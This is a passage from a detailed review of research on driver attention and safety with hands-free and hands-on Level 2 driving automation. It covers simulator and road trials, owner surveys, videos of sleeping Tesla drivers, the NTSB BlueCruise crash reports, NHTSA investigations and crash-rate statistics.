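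A count of long off-road glances, the usual measure in this research, is therefore misleading here. It treats a three-second glance and a 20-second glance as equal, although a driver is far more likely to miss something during the longer one. The number of warnings is even less useful for comparing the two systems, because the hands-on system could not detect where its drivers were looking.

The manual drivers watched the road most. fka used hands-on Level 2 as its main reference, so "similar or improved" attention does not mean drivers were as attentive as in manual driving. The percentages are also far below those on real roads. About three-quarters of the participants said the test setting had affected them, and most of those said they would otherwise have spent less time on the task.

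The benefit of the extra attention depended on the hazard. When roadworks closed the lane ahead, hands-free drivers kept a larger margin, with an average minimum time to collision of 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for hands-on drivers. But when the car in front swerved away to reveal a broken-down vehicle, 17 of 19 drivers in every group, including the manual one, were still in the blocked lane when automatic emergency braking activated five seconds later. Looking up often can help drivers spot a closed lane in advance, but it may not give them earlier warning of a vehicle hidden behind another.

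Across the main hazard scenarios in all four simulator experiments, fka counted six collisions in 253 encounters with hands-on systems (2.4%) and eight in 304 with hands-free ones (2.6%). In the scenario with the hidden vehicle, there was one collision in 60 hands-on encounters and there were five in 97 hands-free ones. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction that critics of hands-free driving would expect. fka advises designers to take care with situations that require sudden steering.

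### Sixty drivers near Munich

The road test ran from February to May 2022. Thirty people borrowed a hands-on car for about five days, then tried a hands-free one. Another 30 drove only a hands-free car. fka compared stretches of driving of about 45 minutes, mostly on the autobahn, and had usable gaze data for 19 to 26 drivers in each condition.

Drivers of hands-free cars still had their hands on the wheel about 45% of the time on average, though this varied widely from person to person. When their hands were off the wheel, they most often kept them in their laps. Some drivers of hands-on cars let go for long periods, as people did with Volvo's hands-on Pilot Assist in the trial by Reagan and colleagues.

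To compare attention fairly, fka calculated how often a gaze camera would have warned the hands-on drivers too. The average was similar for both groups, but a few hands-on drivers would have received very many warnings. This suggests that a camera may most help the minority of drivers who look away for long periods, a benefit that averages can easily hide.

After the system switched itself off, hands-free drivers touched the wheel in 1.7 seconds on average and began to control the car in 1.85 seconds. There was no meaningful difference between hands-free and hands-on drivers in the time they took to begin controlling the car. The median gap between touching the wheel and acting was zero, so hands-free drivers apparently decided what to do while their hands were moving, which would explain how they made up for the time spent reaching for the wheel.

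Researchers also watched video of the switch-offs and rated how well drivers controlled the car. They judged a similar share dangerous in both groups, two of 60 in hands-on cars and six of 241 in hands-free cars. Most of the dangerous cases involved roadworks, where the cars lost track of the lane or ran close to a barrier.

One of the six had a cause more specific to hands-free cars, confusion about the driving mode. These cars could switch between hands-free and hands-on modes, and did so often in rain and spray. Some people drove with their hands off the wheel when the hands-free mode was off. In a car that always requires hands on the wheel, drivers don't have to keep track of when they can let go.

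The road test is seriously flawed as a comparison of attention because an experimenter rode along in the hands-free cars, while the hands-on drivers were alone. Few people would pick up a phone beside a researcher studying their attention, so the experimenter's presence could explain some or all of the favorable result for hands-free driving. The hands-free drives also followed a set route, and everyone who tried both kinds of car tried the hands-on one first.

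fka also acknowledges that its results apply only to short-term use. In the trials with Volvos and Teslas, the signs of inattention grew over weeks. A driver in the Munich test had less than a day to learn how long the camera would tolerate a look away.

Owners in fka's US survey had more experience. Similar shares reported handling a phone at least occasionally with hands-free systems (40%) and hands-on ones (49%). Asked how a driver might avoid the camera's warnings, five people suggested glancing back and forth between the road and the task, and three suggested placing a phone or other object behind the camera so that the driver would seem to be looking the right way. Drivers can learn to avoid a camera's warnings too, although glancing back and forth at least returns their eyes to the road.

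### What happens when Super Cruise lets go

MIT's work on Super Cruise shows what drivers do with free hands on their own trips, with no researcher in the car, though it doesn't compare hands-free with hands-on systems. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, described the first paper, in which Gershon and her colleagues found that control passed between driver and car about ten times per drive. Drivers usually stepped in because they preferred to drive, not because of danger.

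Gershon found "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system", although she had expected people to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway. The short engagements in the Super Cruise logs are consistent with her finding. Drivers who keep taking over are still involved in the driving, but the number of handovers does not show where they look in between.

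The second paper, *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023), covers handovers that drivers did not choose. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system turned itself off 265 times, about once every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from none to 52, so a few people contributed much of the data. The analysis includes the 187 cases in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and the system had been on for at least ten seconds.

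Before the switch-off, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Once the system switched off, the share of drivers with at least one hand on the wheel rose and leveled off after an average of 1.5 seconds.

Drivers took longer to return their eyes to the road. The median share of glances directed at the road fell from 0.91 in the ten seconds before the switch-off to 0.69 in the ten seconds after. It began to recover only after an average of 6.1 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 580 feet, and stayed below its earlier level for the rest of the period.

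When the system switched off, drivers looked more at the instrument cluster, probably to find out why it had stopped and what it was still doing. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper on the same drivers, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer averaged glances over the five seconds before and the five seconds after the switch-off. The cluster's share of glances rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers also put other activities aside, and glances down or at the center of the dashboard, where phones and touchscreens are, fell from 5% to 2%.

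They also shifted their gaze from one place to another 44% more often, but their individual glances away from the road did not get longer. The researchers counted the steering wheel as part of the instrument cluster, so some of these glances must have been at Super Cruise's flashing light bar. An alert on a display also drew drivers' eyes away from the road in the trial with newcomers to Autopilot.

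In 89% of cases, Super Cruise stopped steering but left ACC on, so drivers reasonably wanted to know whether the car would still brake for traffic. A plainer message might have told them sooner. The momentary loss of attention is therefore partly a problem of display design, and nothing in the study suggests that driving hands-free caused it.

Drivers with no hand on the wheel took longer to resume steering, 2.4 seconds compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. (The averages in the much larger Super Cruise logs, which did not record hand position, were mostly a little under three seconds.) At 65 mph, a car travels 57 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds. That could matter in an emergency, but few of these takeovers were emergencies, and Super Cruise continues to center the car until the driver steers. Some drivers may also have taken hold of the wheel because they saw a problem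 coming, which would exaggerate the benefit of having a hand on the wheel.

The Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, whose members include carmakers, suppliers and insurers, supported this work.

### Free hands without the camera

In this table, a hands-on car with a wheel sensor and a hands-free car with a camera differ both in whether the driver must hold the wheel and in how the car monitors the driver.

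| | No gaze camera | Gaze camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Autopilot and Pilot Assist in the month-long trials; fka's hands-on cars | Little evidence from daily use |
| Hands free | Earlier experiments that fka reviewed | Super Cruise; fka's hands-free cars |

In its review of earlier research, fka found that hands-free driving without a gaze camera led to more visual distraction than hands-on Level 2, ACC or manual driving. Several of those studies also found slower or rougher takeovers, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds that the researchers attributed to moving the hands to the wheel. With a camera, three-step warnings increased the time hands-free drivers spent looking at the road and prevented very long looks away.

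Most likely, hands-free driving does some harm and a good driver-monitoring camera offsets it, perhaps more than fully. That supports using a camera, but it doesn't show that drivers monitored by one should also be allowed to take their hands off the wheel. Combining a camera with hands-on driving might be better than either of the packages that carmakers have compared. fka's hands-free cars could be driven that way, but they were in hands-on mode for only 3% to 5% of the measured driving.

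In the carmakers' field data, people using a hands-free system looked at much the same places whether or not their hands were on the wheel, which suggests that holding the wheel would add little visual attention. The camera was the same in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of holding the wheel better than most do. However, drivers chose when to hold the wheel, and may have done so in heavier traffic or when they felt distracted.

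The two kinds of system also differ in where drivers can use them. In the MIT study, Super Cruise's mapped roads were all limited-access highways. Drivers can use many hands-on systems on other roads, where there is more to watch and more that the system can get wrong. A simple comparison of drivers' attention with the two kinds of system would therefore partly measure the difference between highways and ordinary roads.

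The steering can also differ. Drivers in the Munich test found the hands-free cars drove more smoothly and steadily than the hands-on ones. Better steering leaves a driver less to correct, which could encourage either trust or boredom. Some systems also stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within its lane. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars allowed this were less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

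Buyers of hands-free and hands-on systems also differ. In fka's survey, the hands-free users were 44 years old on average and had used their systems for 12 months, while the hands-on users were 39 and had 28 months' experience. If drivers grow less attentive with practice, the hands-free users would seem more attentive simply because they had used their systems for less time. Lending cars to volunteers, as fka did in Munich, removes the differences between buyers, but borrowers tend to be more careful than owners.

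No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared hands-free with hands-on driving over weeks of ordinary use while keeping the camera, the roads and the drivers the same. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined the results of many studies of partial automation, a literature they describe as mixed. Mulhall and colleagues (2026) analyzed takeovers in both a hands-free system, Super Cruise, and a hands-on one, Autopilot, but they examined how the cars moved afterward.

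A trial comparing hands-free with hands-on driving would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could lend people a car with a gaze camera and require hands on the wheel in some weeks but not in others, in random order. If drivers looked away equally often in both conditions, the remaining argument against hands-free driving would be that drivers need a few tenths of a second to grab the wheel.

### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

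Drivers can hit an obstacle while looking at it, and even that trial would leave out this problem, which may be the most serious one for both kinds of monitoring. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers crashed this way. The researchers varied the reminders to supervise and the explicit instructions about the car's limits. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but fka notes in its review that neither measure prevented these crashes.

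Some participants in the experiment had to keep their hands on the wheel and others did not. In a later analysis, Pipkorn and colleagues found that this requirement made no difference to how drivers responded. The drivers who crashed trusted the car more than the others did. After it had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, they saw the danger but did not understand that they had to act.

All the drivers would have passed a gaze camera's check, and those holding the wheel would also have passed a wheel sensor's, but neither check detects whether a driver expects to have to respond.

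fka saw no clear sign of this problem among its own hands-free drivers. But its simulator drives contained repeated failures and system limits, which quickly teach people that the car makes mistakes. An owner whose car has handled the same commute for a year without trouble has learned something quite different, and is closer to the position of Victor's drivers.

One participant in fka's last simulator experiment showed that a driver can obey a warning without supervising the car. The car had begun to drift out of its lane while the driver was looking away, and the hands-free system warned the driver to look at the road. The driver took hold of the wheel and looked up only briefly, without noticing that the car was about to hit the barrier.

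## Owner surveys, footage of misuse and crash investigations

The field trials mostly followed a few dozen volunteers, who all knew that cameras were recording them and so were unlikely to fall asleep at the wheel. The trials were also too small to include many crashes, and most recorded little about what drivers believed their cars could do. Owner surveys, footage of misuse and crash investigations help fill these gaps, but none uses a representative sample of drives.

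### What regular users say

More than half of the Super Cruise users in one survey said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). The survey reached 604 regular users of three systems by phone and online (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 2024). One of the three, ProPILOT Assist, is a hands-on system from Nissan and its luxury brand Infiniti.

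| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Comfortable treating the car as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Hands on the wheel | Not required | Required | Required |
| When the driver steers | Lane centering pauses | Lane centering switches off | Lane centering stays on |
| Lockout | Yes | Yes | No |

With about 200 people in each group, the sampling error is roughly plus or minus seven percentage points for Super Cruise and Autopilot, and between four and five for ProPILOT Assist. The gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain.

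All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than with it off. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than the third group to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Many of them also said they could do these things better with the system on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to consider an activity safe with the system on but unsafe with it off.

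These answers describe self-reported attitudes and habits. Someone can feel comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still watch the road, particularly if a camera system alerts them when they look away. But the attitude matters even when drivers are watching the road. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, the drivers who hit the obstacle while looking at it were those who trusted the car more.

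About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users told IIHS that their system had at some point switched off and would not reactivate, though some were confusing a temporary suspension with a lockout. The figure is plausible given the vehicle logs in the first telematics study of Super Cruise, where 32% of the cars that used the system had at least one lockout in 14 months. By contrast, many ProPILOT Assist users said they had never received an attention reminder. They may have been more attentive, or their cars may have been worse at detecting inattention.

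IIHS suspects that design and marketing explain part of the difference between the groups. Super Cruise commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and the name Autopilot suggests more than the system can do. But the owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men made up a majority of both groups but only about half of ProPILOT Assist owners. The survey also left out people who had tried a system and stopped using it, who may well have been more cautious.

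The table's row on steering may matter more than it seems. In a 2024 IIHS survey on shared steering, owners of systems that let the driver steer without switching off lane centering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. A simple explanation is that drivers have a reason to leave the wheel alone if every small correction switches the system off.

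However, the owners were only predicting what they would do, and they had chosen different brands. Carmakers could test the idea properly by turning shared steering on and off in the same car and filming the driver's hands.

In the earlier survey, a large majority of those who had received attention reminders called them helpful. After IIHS explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

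### Drivers asleep on camera

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a September letter to the US transportation secretary. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that NBC also found 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

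That remark is close to what Bainbridge predicted in 1983, since the improvement in the automation is what made the owner stop supervising it.

Raja Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA whether the videos point to a systemic problem with Tesla's driver monitoring, and what findings would lead the agency to treat that monitoring as a safety defect. He also asked how many crashes since January 2024 involved a drowsy or inattentive driver with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, switched on. That count would be more useful than any number of videos. He asked for answers by September 30, but NHTSA does not appear to have published any by early December. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from his office, lists all the questions.

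The letter also objects to a message that Tesla reportedly added in a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The message recommends a system that needs constant supervision to a driver who the car has just detected is drowsy. NHTSA has raised the same concern with Tesla in writing. However, a drowsy driver is already on the road, and lane centering may keep the car from drifting off it. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk of the driver falling asleep depends on how drowsy drivers behave with the system on, and the videos are not enough to determine that.

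The videos also can't show how common sleeping is, because each one came to light only after somebody filmed a driver, posted the result, and a reporter found it. Bystanders filmed some of the videos, and the drivers themselves filmed others. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes a genre of clips in which owners film their own misuse for attention. Police cases have the same limitation, because they depend on an officer happening to see the driver, and nobody knows how many drivers go unseen. In November 2026, the Ontario Provincial Police stopped a Model Y in Ottawa and charged its driver C$490 for sleeping at the wheel, according to Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*.

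The videos cannot establish how often drivers sleep with the system on, because they provide neither a denominator, such as the hours or miles people drove with it on, nor a way to find every driver who slept. For the same reason, the 17 videos from 2026 do not prove that sleeping is becoming more common. More people may be using the system, or more bystanders may know what to look for.

Individual clips are also hard to interpret. A bystander can't be sure whether a driver with closed eyes is asleep, or which system is on. Carscoops could not tell whether a Model X in one video was running FSD or Autopilot. It notes that current versions of FSD should detect an unresponsive driver and stop the car, which older versions could not do. Some of the 26 videos from before 2026 may therefore show software that few people still use.

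The footage is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the monitoring always keeps drivers awake. If even one of the recent videos is genuine, it does not. The videos don't show how often drivers fall asleep, but Tesla could supply that rate by reporting how often its cars stop because the driver has not responded. Researchers already have this figure for Super Cruise.

### Owners who rarely drive themselves

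Some owners now use supervised automation for most of their driving. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, estimates he relies on FSD about 95% of the time. The headline generalizes from one man's estimate, so it doesn't show how many people drive this way. Still, drivers like him would be in a different situation from those in the field trials. The cars that used Super Cruise in the first telematics study had it on for an average of 14 hours in 14 months, all on highways. Hashimi may pass that total in a few working days, much of it on crowded city streets.

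Hashimi says his driving score in the Uber app rose from 70% to 98%. The score tracks behavior such as braking and acceleration, so it would be just as high if he never watched the road, provided nothing went wrong.

Tesla also promotes the system to older people. In July 2026, it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using FSD to visit family and run errands (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Brian White, a trial lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor eyesight or memory problems make a person a poor backup for the software. No field trial in this literature has studied drivers of that age supervising the system.

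### The Autopilot crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates serious accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. It has published reports on four crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 involving Teslas using Autopilot. Three were fatal. In Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, the cars drove into the sides of trucks crossing their paths. In Culver City, California, the car hit a parked fire truck, and in Mountain View, California, it hit the end of a highway barrier.

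In each case, the probable cause included driver inattention caused by overreliance on the automation, according to the NTSB's report on two later Ford crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). The evidence for inattention was direct in Mountain View, where the driver had been playing a game on a phone. In the other cases, investigators inferred inattention because the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive person would have had time to avoid.

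That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a few of the Autopilot drivers, like some of Victor's test-track drivers, may have seen the obstacle and expected the car to stop.

The NTSB urged six carmakers to stop relying on steering-wheel torque alone to judge whether a driver was engaged. Ford's BlueCruise, which came later, monitors the driver's eyes with a camera, so the two crashes in the 2026 report show how supervision can fail even with that monitoring.

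### Five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda at about 75 mph. The Honda had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking heavily, died.

The monitoring system saved a record of where the Ford driver looked during the last five seconds. He was following directions to a charging station and looked back and forth between the road and the center screen.

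| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Center screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Center screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds, until impact |

He looked at the road for only one second in five during this stretch. Each glance away lasted less than two seconds, so a count of long off-road glances would have been zero. Klauer's 2006 analysis used the total time spent looking away within a six-second window, a measure that would easily have detected his inattention.

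BlueCruise also missed it, classifying the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence throughout the five seconds. This was because the system counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the timer.

It had alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He apparently looked up both times, since neither alert escalated. A log like those from Super Cruise would record two reminders that the driver resolved promptly, but the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

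About two weeks later, the driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, although he might have glanced at the screen. He may have believed this, which is a reason to be careful with owners' survey answers about their own attention.

The driver was also the only safeguard that could be expected to work. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford considered the risk of braking for a road sign or an overpass too great at that speed. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect that generation of automatic emergency braking to reliably recognize a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

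Another driver, in a Chevrolet without cruise control, had come up behind the same Honda and changed lanes in time. She estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds after her lane change.

### Eight days later in Philadelphia

The second BlueCruise crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode was doing 72 mph where the limit was 45. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius both died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered.

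This time, the camera data showed the driver looking toward the windshield for all of the last five seconds. But a still image from two seconds before impact showed an object in her hand, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Its investigators reconstructed the scene with a similar car and found that the system could not distinguish looking at her phone from looking at the road beyond it. She was therefore probably using the phone throughout the five seconds recorded as eyes on the road.

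Her inattention had other likely causes besides trust in the automation. She had been drinking, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment. She was also speeding through a work zone, which is dangerous for a drunk driver in any car. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case was still pending. NTSB (2026) said overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, but the evidence for that is much clearer in the San Antonio crash.

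The NTSB wants Ford's driver monitoring to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and to recognize when drivers are looking at something held between their eyes and the road. Euro NCAP's protocol already requires cars to add up glances, detecting a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. The San Antonio driver exceeded that total, although the protocol restarts the count after a two-second look at the road.

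### What NHTSA found in hundreds of crashes

While the NTSB studies a few crashes in depth, NHTSA, which can require recalls, looked for a pattern across many crashes. It opened a defect investigation into Autopilot in 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024.

By then, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not involved. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

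| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, with enough time for an attentive driver to respond | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in rain | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds. Most drivers still took evasive action late or not at all. NHTSA thought foreseeable misuse had played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

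NHTSA's 2022 interim analysis found that, in the crashes at emergency scenes for which video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data on the driver's actions for 11 collisions, and none of those drivers tried to brake or steer away between five and two seconds before impact. Yet most appeared to have been complying with the car's monitoring. In nine of the 11 cars, Autopilot issued no attention alert until the final minute, if it issued one at all.

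The closing report includes a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Model Y on Autopilot hit a 17-year-old student getting off a school bus. The car was traveling at "highway speeds", according to *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, an article in The Verge copied on Tesla Club Sweden's forum.

NHTSA grouped the 211 frontal crashes together because an attentive driver would have had time to respond, so the grouping already implies that these drivers had time and did not use it. The group's size is more informative, at nearly half of the 467 crashes that NHTSA could classify. The third group shows a different problem, since those drivers may have been watching the road without realizing that they were now steering by themselves.

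NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave the car a great deal of control but did too little to keep the driver engaged. The crash evidence supports this judgment about the design reasonably well, even without data on how many Tesla drivers were inattentive on an ordinary day.

### The recall and the open investigations

In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot. An over-the-air software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autopilot for people who repeatedly failed to respond.

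When NHTSA closed the defect investigation, it opened another to determine whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and NHTSA's own tests of them had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash, so crashes after an update do not by themselves show that it failed. A better test would compare how often attention reminders, lockouts and long glances away from the road occurred per mile in the same cars before and after the update. Tesla has the data to make at least part of that comparison.

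By late 2026, federal agencies had examined or were examining Level 2 systems from both companies.

| Investigation | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, Autopilot | Whether the car kept drivers engaged | Closed in April 2024 |
| NHTSA, Autopilot recall | Whether the December 2023 update worked | No result announced |
| NHTSA, FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million cars, nine incidents | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
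| NHTSA, FSD traffic violations | 2.9 million cars, more than 50 reports | Open since October 2025 |
| NTSB, BlueCruise | The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes | Completed in March 2026 |
| NHTSA, BlueCruise | Collisions with stationary vehicles | Engineering analysis since January 2025, no result announced |

An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. In its analysis of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and whether it then warns the driver early enough. The analysis covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Electrek, Tesla has conceded that its software fix would have prevented only three of the nine.

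In its investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA initially identified six reports in which a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light and collided with another vehicle, according to Osmonbekov. Four of those crashes caused injuries. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. It also asked whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to step in. If a car that has been waiting at a red light suddenly drives off, even a driver watching the road with hands near the wheel may react too late. Such a crash would show that the system required too much of the driver, and it would be wrong to count it as inattention.

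### Selection on the outcome

Investigators open a file because a crash has happened, and a crash is most likely when the automation misses a hazard and the driver misses it too. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. Failed supervision will be common in these files even if it is rare on the road, so they are not good evidence that drivers using Level 2 seldom pay attention.

Suppose two fleets of cars each meet 10,000 hazards that the automation does not handle. Drivers are inattentive at 1% of these moments in the first fleet and at 20% in the second. In both fleets, half of the inattentive drivers crash, but only one in 10,000 of the attentive drivers does.

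| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards met by an inattentive driver | 100 | 2,000 |
| Crashes with an inattentive driver | 50 | 1,000 |
| Crashes with an attentive driver | About 1 | About 1 |
| Share of crashes with an inattentive driver | 98% | 99.9% |

Suppose drivers in one fleet are inattentive 20 times as often as drivers in another, but nearly all crashes in both fleets involve inattention. The share of crashes involving inattention would not show the difference between the fleets. The less attentive fleet would have more crashes, but that count is informative only if we know how much each fleet drove and how many hazards it met.

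The MIT study by Fridman and colleagues found a timely response every time, but it has the opposite bias because it sampled moments when the driver had usually acted. Since crash investigators look only at moments when nobody acted in time, both findings can be correct for the same population of drivers.

Like the Super Cruise logs, crash files lack a comparison with manual driving. People also hit stopped vehicles when driving manually, and some of the drivers in these files might have been looking at a phone even without automation.

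Crash files are good at showing how safeguards fail together. The San Antonio record shows, to a fifth of a second, how a driver could respond to two alerts, pass the camera's attention check and still not see a car. Field trial averages don't contain this information, and an engineer can use it to change the timer without knowing how many other drivers behave the same way.

The crashes that become known are also a selected sample. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, including those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Through December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35, according to the NTSB. Tesla accounted for about 85% of all reports, although Level 2 systems are also common in other makers' new cars.

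Some of that difference may reflect how the systems perform and how much people use them, but a carmaker that collects little data can also appear to have few crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data the cars sent back, while Ford's data programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it.

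## Crash rates with and without Level 2

Crash files contain only the moments when supervision failed. A crash rate avoids that problem by dividing crashes by all the miles driven. But it measures the driver and the system together, so a low crash rate with Level 2 on is not evidence that drivers are attentive. Drivers could look away twice as often and still crash less per mile if ACC and lane centering prevent more crashes than the extra glances cause.

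A fair comparison also requires similar cars, drivers, roads and traffic with and without Level 2. Nobody appears to have matched all four so far.

### Eight crashes in Super Cruise cars

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) uses police records from 12 states to identify crashes involving Cadillacs. GM paid for the work and employed some of the researchers. Cars with Super Cruise also have automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance and blind-spot alerts, which prevent crashes even without Super Cruise. The researchers therefore compared them only with Cadillacs that had those features but lacked Super Cruise.

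The researchers found 2,351 crashes, but only 276 were of a usable type and happened on roads where Super Cruise works. Of those, 18 involved a car equipped with Super Cruise, and 11 of the 18 were types of crash the system might affect: sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, single cars leaving the road, and cars running into the vehicle ahead. For eight of the 11, GM's logs showed whether Super Cruise was on.

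With so little data, Leslie and colleagues tried three statistical approaches.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the share of relevant crashes with Super Cruise on to the share of distance with it on | 1 of 8 crashes (12.5%), against 18% of distance |
| Compare the share of crashes involving cars with Super Cruise to those cars' share of the fleet | For the CT6 sedan, 7 of 12 sideswipes, 1 of 7 road departures and 2 of 4 rear-end crashes, against 34% of the fleet |
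| Compare relevant crashes to control crashes, in cars with and without Super Cruise | Odds ratios of 1.07 to 1.85 for sideswipes and 0.57 to 0.60 for rear-end crashes |

The third approach, called quasi-induced exposure, replaces the missing mileage data with a count of how often other drivers hit a car from behind, which depends mainly on how much that car is on the road. If cars with a feature have 10 sideswipes for every 100 times another car hits them from behind, and cars without it have 20, the odds ratio is 0.5.

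None of the differences was statistically significant. The odds ratios for sideswipes were all above 1, which is unfavorable to Super Cruise, but the highest has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 5.44, which includes 1. The lowest, 1.07, comes from the comparison whose control was crashes on roads where Super Cruise does not work. Cars with Super Cruise apparently had more sideswipes on those roads too, so the system is unlikely to be the cause.

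One crash in eight is similarly uninformative. If Super Cruise made no difference, the expected number of crashes with it on would be 18% of eight, or 1.4, and there would be one or none 56% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.3% to 53%, so the crash rate with Super Cruise on could be anything from almost zero to about five times the rate with it off. In the one crash, the car hit the vehicle ahead at around the time Super Cruise malfunctioned, and the researchers could not tell whether the system had contributed.

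Low use makes any effect on crashes hard to detect. With Super Cruise on for 18% of the distance, even a perfect system would prevent only 18% of the relevant crashes. Leslie and colleagues considered a more realistic system that prevents a fifth of relevant crashes while it is on and that drivers use for 20% of the distance. It would reduce total relevant crashes by 4%. If a quarter of the cars had the system, the researchers would need 14,542 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but their largest test of this kind had 73.

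A 20% increase in crashes would be about as hard to detect as a 20% decrease, so the null result is consistent with the system either reducing or increasing crashes. Leslie and colleagues call the result "not a definitive conclusion" that there is no effect.

### Zero crashes in 4.5 million miles

In the two telematics studies of Super Cruise, drivers covered about 4.5 million miles with the system on, and no car sent an automatic crash notification. Dividing three by the number of miles gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.66 crashes with a notification per million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles.

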